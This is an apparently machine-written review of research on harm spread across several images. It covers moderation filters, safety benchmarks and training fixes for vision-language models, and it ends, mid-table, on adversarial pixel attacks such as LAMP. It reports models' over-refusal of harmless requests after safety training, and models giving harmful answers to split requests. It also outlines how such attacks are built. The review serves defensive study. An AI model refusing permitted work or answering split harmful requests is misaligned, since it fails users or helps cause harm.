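A typical image filter gives each picture a score, s, for how harmful it seems, and flags the picture if the score is above a threshold, t. The obvious way to apply this to a set of N pictures is to flag the set if any picture in it scores too high:

flag the set if max(s₁, s₂, ..., s_N) > t

If every picture passes on its own, the highest score is at most the threshold t, so the set passes too. A lower threshold might catch the overdose set, but it would also flag harmless sets that include pills or someone asleep.

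A filter that adds up the scores of individual pictures can catch a set of several mildly suspicious ones, but it can't always separate harmful combinations from harmless ones. Suppose that pictures A and B are harmful together, and so are C and D, while A with C and B with D are harmless. If the pictures' scores are a, b, c and d and the threshold is t, flagging both harmful pairs requires a + b > t and c + d > t, so the four scores must add up to more than 2t. The harmless pairs contain the same four pictures, so at least one of those pairs must also score above t. To avoid this false alarm, the filter has to judge the pictures together.

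An operator whose filter accepts only one image can paste the pictures into a single composite. The filter then receives the whole set, but it still has to infer their combined meaning, and each picture may be less detailed.

### The Tsinghua test

Lv and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, published the most direct test of such filters in July 2026. Their dataset has 1,434 unsafe sets in seven categories:

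| Category | Unsafe sets |
| --- | --- |
| Regulated goods | 289 |
| Hate and extremism | 270 |
| Violence and conflict | 239 |
| Self-harm | 207 |
| Gore and disturbing content | 179 |
| Financial and economic crime | 130 |
| Sexual content | 120 |

Most of the unsafe sets consist of AI-generated pictures. Others come from 640 sets that the researchers took from two existing collections of multi-image questions and relabelled.

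Each set had to be harmful as a whole but contain only pictures that were harmless alone. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked this first, and a set received an automatic label only if all three agreed. They often disagreed, so the researchers also recruited four PhD-level annotators, with two reviewing each set independently. The annotators looked at each picture alone before judging the whole set, and gave a reason based on what was visible. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and revised or removed sets that remained ambiguous.

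They then added an equal number of safe sets and divided the total into 2,294 sets for training and 574 for testing, with as many safe sets as unsafe ones in each group. The table shows the percentage of unsafe sets that each filter flagged (recall) and the percentage of safe sets that it passed. MiShield-8B is the researchers' own filter, and Llama Guard 4 is Meta's.

| Filter | Recall, separate images | Safe sets passed, separate | Recall, composites | Safe sets passed, composites |
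| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation | – | – | 16.38 | 96.52 |
| Baidu | – | – | 21.95 | 96.52 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 10.45 | 95.12 |
| Tencent | – | – | 29.97 | 83.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.61 | 93.73 | 58.54 | 89.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.08 | 67.25 | 64.11 | 90.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.06 | 81.18 | 71.43 | 90.24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.84 | 77.35 | 60.98 | 92.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.95 | 96.17 | 40.42 | 98.95 |
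| Llama Guard 4 | 5.57 | 99.30 | 9.41 | 98.61 |
| MiShield-8B | 91.99 | 90.24 | 70.03 | 96.86 |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini helped to label the data, which may flatter their scores.

### The commercial moderation services

The four services in the top rows are made for single images, so Lv and colleagues tested them only on composites, with each set's pictures pasted into one image. All four missed at least 70% of the unsafe sets. Without results for the same pictures submitted one at a time, it isn't clear whether combining them affected detection.

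OpenAI's service flagged only 47 of the 287 unsafe sets, partly because its hate, harassment and illicit-activity categories apply only to text and get a score of 0 when it receives an image without text. The closest categories in the Tsinghua data are hate and extremism, regulated goods, and financial crime, which together make up 689 of the 1,434 unsafe sets.

If the test has the same mix, about 149 of its unsafe sets belong to the other four categories. Even if all 47 flagged sets were among those, the service would have caught only 32% of them. The gap in coverage therefore explains only part of the poor result, because the service missed most of the sets it could in principle have flagged. The model behind the service is also old. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives performance figures only for text, so there is no official result on images to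 compare with the 16.38%.

### What a composite loses

Of the nine models tested on both separate images and composites, seven had lower recall on composites. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer unsafe sets on composites and also passed fewer safe ones. Claude, Gemini and MiShield flagged far fewer unsafe sets but passed more safe ones, so composites made them less likely to flag any set, safe or unsafe.

Lost detail is one likely cause. With its default settings for GPT-5.4, OpenAI shrinks an image until its longer side is at most 2,048 pixels and the whole image fits into 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Three images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels sent separately take up 1,024 patches each, or 3,072 in total. Pasted side by side, they form a strip 3,072 pixels wide, which OpenAI reduces to about 2,048 by 683 pixels, or 1,408 patches, less than half as many. In 2025, Anthropic described a similar limit for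 Claude of about 1,600 tokens per image.

In *More Images, More Problems*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) compared separate images with composites without this loss, by resizing the pictures so that both formats used about the same number of tokens. They gave six older open models four tasks, such as counting objects across pictures and finding the odd one out. The models averaged 36.5% with separate images and 39.7% with composites, and did better with composites in 16 of the 24 comparisons. So pasting pictures together doesn't seem to harm understanding much in itself, at least for these models.

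Results from *RealBench* (2025), a test based on posts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, also suggest that composites lose detail. GPT-4o's average score fell from 40.7 with separate images to 35.5 with composites. On the easier questions that required reading text in the images, its score fell from 67.9 to 48.9, but on the easier task of finding images that match a sentence, it rose from 65.3 to 71.8. InternVL-2.0-26B's average score rose from 9.3 with separate images to 25.4 with composites, so a composite can evidently help a model that can't handle several images.

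Lv and colleagues don't give the size or layout of their composites, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's 17-point loss came from shrinking. The loss may be smaller with newer models. OpenAI's default settings for GPT-6 Astra would leave the three-picture strip at full size.

### Missed harm against false alarms

With separate images, Claude caught 270 of the 287 unsafe sets and GPT-5.4 caught 217. But Claude passed only 193 safe sets, compared with 269 for GPT-5.4. Choosing Claude would therefore mean 53 fewer misses and 76 more false alarms. On this test, Claude is the better choice if a miss does more than about 1.4 times as much damage as a false alarm.

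On a real platform, harmful sets would be much rarer than one in two. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sets are unsafe and that the filters perform as they did in the test:

| Filter | Unsafe sets caught | Unsafe sets missed | Safe sets not passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation, composites | 16 | 84 | 3,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 24 | 6,300 |
| MiShield-8B | 92 | 8 | 9,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 6 | 32,700 |

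Claude would now catch 18 more unsafe sets than GPT-5.4, but it would also hold up about 26,400 more safe ones. To justify choosing Claude, a miss would have to be over 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. Even GPT-5.4 would hold up more than 80 safe sets for each unsafe one it caught, so an operator could hardly block everything it flags without a further check.

False alarms would probably be less common in practice, because some of the test's safe image sets were designed to look suspicious and most uploads would be easier to recognise as harmless. One set shows tickets or collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records. These images fit a meeting of hobbyists, but GPT-5.4 reported an illegal deal.

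Claude's figure of 67.25% also makes it seem to flag safe sets more often than it did. In the published results, 85.17% of the sets Claude flagged were unsafe. Since it correctly flagged 270, it must have flagged 317 in total, of which 47 were safe. That leaves another 47 safe sets that Claude neither flagged nor passed, apparently because it gave no valid label. The cause is unclear, but refusals seem unlikely because Claude labelled every unsafe set. If the operator let the unlabelled sets through, 83.6% of the safe sets would pass, with no loss of recall on this test.

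These figures describe one setting for each filter. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, so an operator could change the balance between recall and false alarms by moving the threshold. Rewording the instruction might have a similar effect for the answering models. A fairer comparison would report each filter's recall at the same false-alarm rate.

### How MiShield learns to connect pictures

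Lv and colleagues built MiShield-8B by further training Qwen3-VL-8B, which had caught only 44.95% of the unsafe sets. Das and colleagues had found a related weakness in Qwen3-VL-8B, which counted objects well when they were all in one image but less well when they were spread over several.

To create the training material, a stronger model wrote an analysis of each set in three stages:

1. It listed three to five important things in each picture, such as objects, people, gestures and emotions.
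2. It described how things in different pictures relate to one another.
3. It concluded what the whole set implies and whether that is safe.

The researchers then had each analysis cut to three sentences, one per stage, to remove details and weak connections that had no bearing on the verdict. They trained Qwen3-VL to reproduce this text and the correct label by minimising

loss = −log p(analysis, label | images, instruction)

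where p is the probability that the model gives to the analysis and label when it sees the images and the instruction. The loss falls towards 0 as that probability approaches 1.

After training, MiShield caught 264 unsafe sets, up from 129, but its false alarms rose from 11 to 28. Its accuracy was 91.11%, compared with 84.67% for GPT-5.4, the next most accurate system. Only Claude had higher recall. MiShield did better on regulated goods and violence, where the evidence is usually a concrete object or act, than on sexual content and gore.

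To find out which parts of the analysis matter, Lv and colleagues trained versions with one part missing:

| Training text | Accuracy | Correct sets out of 574 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 91.11% | 523 |
| Without the final conclusion | 90.77% | 521 |
| Without the safety deduction | 90.42% | 519 |
| Without the relations between pictures | 90.07% | 517 |
| Without the things in each picture | 87.97% | 505 |

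These sets are harmful because of the relations, yet leaving the relations out lowered the number of correct answers by only six. Lv and colleagues argue that the remaining sentences still carry much of the same information. Differences of two to six sets could also be chance. Only the drop of 18 sets from leaving out the things in each picture is large enough to take seriously.

The paper is also unclear about which model these figures describe. It names the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B as the model used in this comparison, but the complete version's score is the 8B model's. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 87.63% for the complete 4B version. If the shortened versions are 4B models, they all did better than the complete one.

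The comparison doesn't include a version of MiShield trained on labels alone, so it doesn't show whether the written analysis helps. In the paper's sample outputs, the label comes before the analysis. If MiShield generates them in that order, the analysis can't influence the label for a new set of images, and any benefit must come from training on the analyses.

### Training and test sets from the same source

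MiShield's advantage over the other systems is partly due to training on data similar to the test set. Both sets come from the same pipeline, with the same categories, image generators and labelling rules. GPT-5.4 and the others were not trained on data from that pipeline.

Most of the unsafe sets consist of generated images, but Lv and colleagues don't report how common these are in the safe sets. If they are much less common there, MiShield could have scored well partly by recognising the look of generated images.

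The researchers also kept some harm categories out of training and tested MiShield on those. It reached 86.7% accuracy, against 84.7% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. This is good evidence that MiShield learned more than the specific harms in its training data. The new categories came from the same pipeline, however, so the test doesn't settle whether relying on generated pictures affects the results. MiShield also did well on two outside datasets, with 77.86% on UnsafeBench and 83.27% on LlavaGuard, but both contain only single images, so they don't test whether it can connect several. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not resemble what people post on social media.

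The labels are debatable in some cases too. One test set, officially labelled safe, combines a meat stall with anatomical models of organs. Another, officially labelled unsafe, combines a butcher's counter with men in lab coats handling mannequins. MiShield got both wrong, classifying the first as a trade in human remains and the second as harmless. Many people would probably struggle to say why the labels differ. When annotators reviewed MiShield's answers on 200 test sets, they agreed with 88.0% of its verdicts and found 84.5% of its explanations reasonable.

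### Why Llama Guard 4 caught almost nothing

Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 of the 287 unsafe sets, a recall of 5.57%. Lv and colleagues present it as an example of a model trained specifically for safety, but it did worse than all the general-purpose models.

The test doesn't match the model's intended use, however. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a filter that judges a picture together with a prompt's text. Meta warns that it isn't designed to classify images alone and doesn't support AI-generated images. None of the sets in the test included a user's message, and most of the unsafe ones consist of generated images. The 5.57% is therefore a reason for caution about screening uploaded pictures with Llama Guard 4, but it is weak evidence of how the model performs in a conversation.

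Multiple images alone should not have been a problem for Llama Guard 4. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the developers trained the model on prompts with multiple images, mostly two to five, and tested it mostly with three. On Meta's own multi-image test, it had a recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Llama Guard 3, which received only the last image of each prompt, had a recall about 20 points lower.

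Meta's 61% doesn't show whether filters notice harm spread over several images either. It comes from output filtering, where Llama Guard checks another model's reply, and the harm in those cases may have been visible in a single image or in the text. Output filtering could still help against harm spread over several images, because a reply may state what the images only imply. But it depends on what the answering model writes, and it can't protect a platform that only displays the images to other users.

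## How models respond when a harmful request is spread over several images

The filters that Lv and colleagues tested screen a set of images before any model answers. Without such a filter, the answering model has to detect that harmless-looking pictures and a neutral question together form a harmful request. Some published attacks exploit models' failures to detect this.

### Nineteen models on MIR-SafetyBench

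In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on MIR-SafetyBench, a collection of 2,676 harmful requests that each combine a written instruction with two to four generated images. The requests cover hate speech, harassment, violence, self-harm, illegal activities and privacy.

The benchmark sorts requests by how their images relate to one another. Temporally related images show stages of an event. Spatial relations concern places and settings, and semantic relations concern things that belong together or form a whole. Logical relations require an analogy, a cause or a division into parts.

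A classifier labelled each answer harmful or safe. The share of harmful answers ranged from 15.25% for GPT-5.1 to 87.63% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All eleven open models designed for several images scored above 70%. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for five models, with averages for each family of relations weighted by the number of requests:

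| Model | Temporal | Spatial | Semantic | Logical | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86.0 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.63 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 71.7 | 69.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 35.8 | 48.5 | 31.7 | 57.8 | 46.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 37.2 | 39.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.9 | 18.5 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 15.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that relations requiring more abstract thinking carry more risk. That fits GLM-4.1V and LLaVA-1.5, which did worst on logical relations, but not the two newest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did worst on temporal relations and best on analogies.

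### Requests that had already worked once

These rates are probably higher than they would be on an unselected set of requests, because the researchers kept only requests that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered in a way the classifier labelled harmful. Models that resemble Qwen2.5-VL-7B are likely to fail on the same requests.

Selecting benchmark requests by one model's harmful answers can make similar models look more harmful than unrelated ones. As an invented example, suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 500 of 1,000 candidate requests harmfully, and those 500 become the benchmark. Two other models each answer 500 of the 1,000 harmfully as well. The first resembles Qwen2.5-VL-7B and answers 400 of the benchmark requests harmfully, while the second is unrelated and does so for 250. Their harmful-response rates on the benchmark are therefore 80% and 50%, although both have a rate of 50% on the full set.

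Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, had the highest rate among models without a separate reasoning stage, at 85.61%. But GLM-4.1V, from another developer, had a higher rate, so belonging to that family can't explain all the high rates. The same classifier chose the requests and scored the final answers. If it tends to misclassify a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, the benchmark will contain too many requests that produce such answers.

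Chen and colleagues compared two versions of 546 harmful questions, one that used several images and one that put the harmful meaning into a single image. GPT-4o answered 19.4% of the single-image versions harmfully and 65.2% of the multi-image ones. For GLM-4.1V, the rates were 60.3% and 85.5%. The selection also affects this comparison, because every multi-image version had already worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the researchers describe no such selection for the single-image versions.

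The rate for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B also rose, from 26.7% to 57.9%, although this model accepts only one image and received the pictures pasted side by side. Part of the gap must therefore come from something other than separate image inputs, such as how the requests were selected or worded.

### Does better reasoning bring more harm?

The title of the paper refers to its main hypothesis. A weak model may fail to connect the pictures and give a harmless answer, while a stronger one works out what the user wants and provides it. The evidence comes mostly from comparing related models:

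| Models compared | Harmful answers, first model | Harmful answers, second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL, standard and reasoning versions | 74.74% | 78.21% |
| InternVL3-38B and its reasoning counterpart, Skywork-R1V3-38B | 81.43% | 85.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 32 billion parameters | 74.22% | 85.61% |
| InternVL3, 8 and 78 billion parameters | 77.80% | 74.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 58.63% | 69.58% |
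| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.16% | 50.15% |

The second model in each row, which should be the better reasoner, gave more harmful answers in four of the six comparisons. With 2,676 requests, even the gaps of 3 to 4 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But related models also differ in their training, so the gaps may not come from reasoning ability.

The most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, don't follow the pattern. They reason better than any of the open models tested, yet had the lowest rates of harmful responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that models near the limit of their ability concentrate on solving the puzzle, whereas the strongest models solve it easily and can still attend to safety. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Google put more work into safety training. The results fit both explanations, because the benchmark doesn't vary ability and safety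 training separately.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that larger open models are more harmful. Its multi-image safety dataset, MIS, has 2,185 test requests, each combining two images with a neutral question. The researchers didn't select these requests by whether a model had answered them harmfully. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave harmful answers more often. The rate of harmful answers rose from 90% to 93% for Qwen2-VL, from 81% to 86% for InternVL2.5, and from 81% to 92% for LLaVA-OneVision.

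Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning within a single model by adding a general instruction to think step by step. On the larger part of the test, this raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate from 90.03% to 95.88%. Because the model was the same, differences in training can't explain the rise. The researchers think that a model that doesn't detect the harmful intent uses the extra reasoning to write a more detailed answer.

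The link between reasoning and harmful answers also appears when requests contain only one image. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 3,801 such requests. The standard version of Llama-3.2V with 11 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 14.68% of them, and the reasoning version to 43.70%. The increase was much smaller for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 11.31% to 15.34%, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 12.80% to 13.96%.

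The large increase for Llama may have occurred because training it to reason weakened its earlier safety training. The reasoning version refused half as often as the standard one. Better understanding is an unlikely cause, because the reasoning version gave relevant answers less often, 70% of the time compared with 84%. Size had no consistent effect in this test. Larger Qwen3-VL reasoning models were safer, but the rate for InternVL2.5 fell from 40.12% at 8 billion parameters to 28.57% at 38 billion, then rose to 31.49% at 78 billion.

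### Why a safe answer may not be a refusal

To find out why some answers were safe, Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort them into four kinds. An explained refusal names the harm, and a bare refusal gives no reason. In a misunderstanding, the model misses the point of the request. In an evasion, it stays on the topic but offers only harmless generalities. The table converts their figures into percentages of all answers:

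| Model | Harmful | Explained refusal | Bare refusal | Misunderstanding | Evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 73.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2 | 43.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Kimi-VL, standard | 74.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Kimi-VL, reasoning | 78.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
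| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers less often than GPT-4o-mini, but it refused only 2% of the requests. Most of its safe answers missed what was being asked or gave little useful information. A more capable model with the same safety training might give harmful answers to many of the same requests.

The two versions of Kimi-VL fit this explanation well. The reasoning version misunderstood requests less often, by 3.2 percentage points, and gave harmful answers more often, by 3.5 points. The fit is weaker for InternVL3-38B and Skywork, where misunderstandings fell by 1.5 points and harmful answers rose by 3.9. The rest of that increase came from fewer refusals and evasions.

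The same figures help explain why the largest InternVL3 model did not follow the pattern. It refused 11.3% of requests, while the version with 38 billion parameters refused 2.3%. This 9-point difference is more than enough to account for the largest model's lower rate of harmful answers.

Misunderstanding and evasion are hard to tell apart, because DeepSeek-R1 had to infer from an answer whether the model had recognised the request. A vague reply could be a deliberate attempt to avoid harm or the best answer the model could give. Refusals are easier to identify, and they differ clearly between GPT-5.1 and the open models.

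### What attention entropy shows

Chen and colleagues also looked inside four open models for signs of overload. They measured attention entropy, which is low when a model draws mostly on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. If p₁ to p_N are the shares of attention that go to each of N tokens, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ... + p_N ln p_N)

H is 1.39 when four tokens each receive a quarter of the attention, but only 0.17 when one token receives 97% and the others 1% each.

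The researchers divided each answer into segments and averaged the attention entropy in every layer. With several images, attention was more concentrated in harmful answers than in safe ones. This difference appeared in many layers of the two models without a reasoning stage, but in the two reasoning models it appeared mainly near the beginning of the answer, where the model works through the problem. They found no clear pattern with single images.

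The researchers suggest that a model under heavy load may concentrate on solving the task and neglect safety, much as people drop secondary goals during demanding work. Their measurements don't test this explanation, because they compared average values for different requests and never changed a model's attention to see whether its answer became safer. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues cut specific attention links in their study of irrelevant images and measured how many errors disappeared.

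The kinds of safe answer are another reason for caution. In all four models, explained refusals made up less than 4% of the safe answers, and most of the rest were evasions. The researchers also left out answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which would exclude most bare refusals, so they mainly compared detailed harmful answers with long, vague safe ones. A detailed answer might concentrate attention simply because it refers to particular things in the images.

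### Training models to reason about risk

The MIS test has two main parts. In 1,675 requests, at least one of the two images shows something visibly dangerous, and in the other 510, neither does. Visible danger made little difference to most open models, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 46.21% of the requests with it and 65.29% of those without.

Instructions and self-checks were of limited use. When Ding and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to assess the safety of each request before answering, it still gave harmful answers to about 70% of them. With ECSO, a defence in which a model judges its own answers, InternVL2.5-8B still gave harmful answers to more than 80%.

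The researchers had more success with a training method called MIRage. It uses 4,000 two-image requests from MIS and 500 ordinary questions. A larger model wrote the training answers, which describe both images, explain the risk that arises when they are combined with the question, and end with a safe response. The training requests use openly dangerous wording, while the test questions are neutral, so a model can't pass the test just by recognising dangerous words.

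After this training, four open models gave harmful answers to 2% or fewer of the requests in every part of the test. InternVL2.5-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 80.12% to 0.24% on the first part and from 84.51% to 0.20% on the second. It explained the risk in nearly all of its safe answers.

To see what the explanations add, the researchers trained two other versions of the same model. One learned from text without images, and the other from answers rewritten to begin with "I'm sorry". They used MSSBench to check whether the models could distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. It pairs the same harmless question with different pictures, so that a plain answer is appropriate in one case and a warning in the other. The table gives percentages:

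| Version of InternVL2.5-8B | Harmful answers, no visible danger | MSSBench, safe cases correct | MSSBench, unsafe cases correct | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 84.51 | 99.67 | 3.00 | 60.47 |
| Text only | 40.39 | 99.00 | 14.67 | 60.53 |
| "I'm sorry" answers | 0.00 | 43.67 | 72.67 | 59.86 |
| MIRage | 0.20 | 87.67 | 40.00 | 61.30 |

The apologetic answers stopped harmful responses just as well, but the model then failed on most of the safe cases. Over the two halves of MSSBench, the version with apologies averaged 58% and MIRage 64%, up from 51% before training. A model that always answered, or always warned, would average 50%. The explanations therefore made the model somewhat better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, though it still missed 60% of the unsafe cases.

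### What the near-zero rates leave out

General ability in the table is the average score on five tests of image understanding. For InternVL2.5-8B, it rose by 0.83 points after MIRage training, and the other three models also improved slightly. InternVL2.5-8B's score on MuirBench, which consists of ordinary multi-image questions, rose from 51.35% to 54.15%, so the training didn't make the model reject every set of images.

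Ding and colleagues' method made the model more cautious about harmless requests that look risky. On MOSSBench, which contains 300 such requests, the model's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 5.67% to 20.33%. Its accuracy on the safe cases in MSSBench fell by 12 points. The researchers argue that some of these errors are helpful answers with an added warning, such as tennis advice that mentions the safety of the child in the picture. This may be a small drawback, but it contradicts their claim that the method involves no trade-off.

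The MIS test contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure how often a model warns about harmless ones. A model that warned about every pair of pictures would get a perfect score. The training and test images also come from the same source, as they did for MiShield.

Results on other tests varied much more. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 each got 2.67% of the unsafe MSSBench cases right. MIRage raised this to 32.95% for Qwen2-VL but only 15.00% for MiniCPM, although both had almost stopped giving harmful answers on MIS. The near-zero rates on MIS are good evidence that the training works on requests of the same kind, but they don't reliably predict how well it works on other tests.

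### Newer models and everyday risks

The newest models tested on MIR-SafetyBench, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a related problem. Its 195 conversations have three or four user messages and usually two or three images. The user's goal is always harmless, but something earlier in the conversation makes the next step dangerous. For example, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes for a cold dish on the same board, which is now empty but may not be clean.

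A model passed only if it dealt with the risk and gave no unsafe advice at any point. The researchers also tried sending all the messages and images in one request. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each model handled safely:

| Model | Message by message | All in one request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.65 | 92.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.48 | 89.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.91 | 88.21 |
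| Kimi-K3 | 71.97 | 70.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.04 | 56.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.03 | 31.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 6.15 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 2.91 | 3.59 |

Sending everything together improved some models' results and worsened others', while replacing the images with written descriptions improved the results of 14 of the 16 models tested. MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 30.6 points with the descriptions, so a large part of its difficulty was getting the relevant facts from the images.

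In these conversations, better understanding makes a model safer, because a model that can't connect the images overlooks a danger and gives bad advice. Chen and colleagues propose the opposite effect on MIR-SafetyBench, where the same failure may keep a model safe because it can't help with the harmful request. Whether stronger reasoning makes a model safer therefore depends partly on whether the harm comes from the user's intent or from a risk the user hasn't noticed.

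Deng and colleagues also included a type of control that MIS lacks. In 60 conversations, they changed one earlier message to remove the danger but kept the images and the final question. GPT-6 Sol told the user to go ahead in 17.2% of trials with the danger and 85.0% without it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. Both models were clearly responding to the danger rather than warning about everything, though Claude still did not tell the user to go ahead in about a quarter of the safe trials.

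On these everyday risks, training on MIS lowered the share of conversations that Qwen3-VL-8B handled safely from 2.91% to 1.20% for the standard version and from 6.15% to 1.88% for the reasoning version. That is a drop from about six conversations to two and from about twelve to four. Deng and colleagues trained with steps five times as large as Ding and colleagues had used for Qwen2-VL, and don't mention adding ordinary questions, so a more careful attempt might have done less damage. The best of the five safety methods they tried, which retrieves lessons from earlier cases without further training, handled only 12.99% of conversations safely.

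## Pixel changes that spread from some images to the rest

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses every image in the set, but someone who buys an advertisement on a web page controls only the image in that advertisement. Human visitors would see misleading words on it, so this attacker has a reason to make pixel changes too small for people to notice.

### One pattern for many pictures

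Many pixel attacks compute a new pattern for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern can work on most pictures. Their pattern v has to meet two conditions:

- v changes no colour value by more than ξ.
- label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of all images x.

The limit ξ keeps the pattern faint, and δ is the share of images on which it may fail. With ξ = 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, patterns for six image classifiers changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of photographs that were not used to compute them. A pattern made for one classifier also changed 39% to 74% of the other classifiers' labels.

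An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation once, on a model that anyone can download, and add it to images later. LAMP, the attack by Ishmam and colleagues, took 48 hours of GPU time to train and takes half a second to apply, whereas an earlier attack that optimises each image separately took 600 seconds.

The advertiser knows their own picture and could tailor a pattern to it, but they can't prepare for the rest of the page. LAMP tries to deal with this by training on many different sets of images.

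### What LAMP trains its patterns to do

Ishmam and colleagues trained the patterns on Mantis-CLIP, an open model made for several images, using 17,000 examples from its own training data. They left the model unchanged and adjusted only the patterns, with five objectives:

1. Wrong answers: make the correct words in the answer less likely.
2. Different internal states: push the numbers that represent the input in each layer of the language model away from their values for unaltered images.
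3. Different attention: change which tokens the model draws on. The measure used here looks for the places where the two attention patterns match worst, because an average could hide a large change in a few places.
4. Contagion: make tokens from the clean images and the text attend more to the altered images.
5. Index suppression: make an altered image's tokens attend less to its number in the sequence.

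The last objective is meant to make the attack work at any position in a set of images. It weakens the connection Mantis learns between each image and the label that comes with it, such as "image 2", because that connection might make a pattern work only in the position where the attacker trained it.

The table averages the published success rates on Mantis-CLIP over five benchmarks as the researchers added one objective at a time:

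| Objectives | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answers only | 53.9% |
| + different internal states | 58.6% |
| + different attention | 64.0% |
| + contagion | 69.5% |
| + index suppression | 71.9% |

The best earlier attack averaged 51.5% on the same model, so most of LAMP's lead comes from objectives that are not specific to sets of images.

### What the success rates count

In the main experiment, Ishmam and colleagues altered two images per question and changed each colour value by at most 12 steps out of 255. Across five benchmarks and seven open models, including Mantis-CLIP itself, LAMP had an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier methods.

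The paper defines success as an incorrect output and doesn't mention excluding questions that a model gets wrong anyway. Those are common on these benchmarks. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mantis*, published the accuracy of six of the seven models without any attack. The table compares the resulting error rates, averaged over the same five benchmarks, with LAMP's success rates:

| Model | Errors without an attack | LAMP success rate |
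| --- | --- | --- |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 35.5% | 72.4% |
| Mantis-SigLIP | 37.3% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-CLIP | 39.6% | 71.9% |
| VILA-1.5 | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.6% | 79.9% |

LAMP's success rates were highest on the three models that make the most mistakes without an attack. One of its lowest rates was on Mantis-CLIP, even though the researchers had trained the patterns on that model. In the 2016 experiments, every pattern worked best on the network it was made for. These results suggest that LAMP's success rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway, though weaker models may also be easier to mislead.

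Other figures suggest that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. An earlier attack, Jailbreak-MLLM, has a reported success rate of 36.15% against VILA-1.5 on the Mantis-Eval benchmark, where the model gets 48.85% of questions wrong without any attack. If those mistakes counted, the attack would have made the model more accurate. But the 36.15% figure is doubtful, because the paper reports the same five rates for Jailbreak-MLLM against LLaVA-1.6 as against VILA-1.5, and elsewhere gives the VILA-1.5 rate on Mantis-Eval as 15.56%.

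The published figures don't show whether the success rates include ordinary mistakes. If they do, LAMP added about 32 percentage points of errors on Mantis-CLIP, and the best earlier attack added about 12. LAMP would then be less than half as strong as its success rate implies, but further ahead of the earlier methods.

### Errors close to guessing

A success rate also has to be compared with what guessing would produce. The table does this for Mantis-CLIP, with error rates without an attack and from guessing based on the results of Jiang and colleagues:

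| Benchmark | Images per question | Errors without an attack | Errors from guessing | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLVR2 | 2 | 15.3% | 51.1% | 30.6% | 52.7% |
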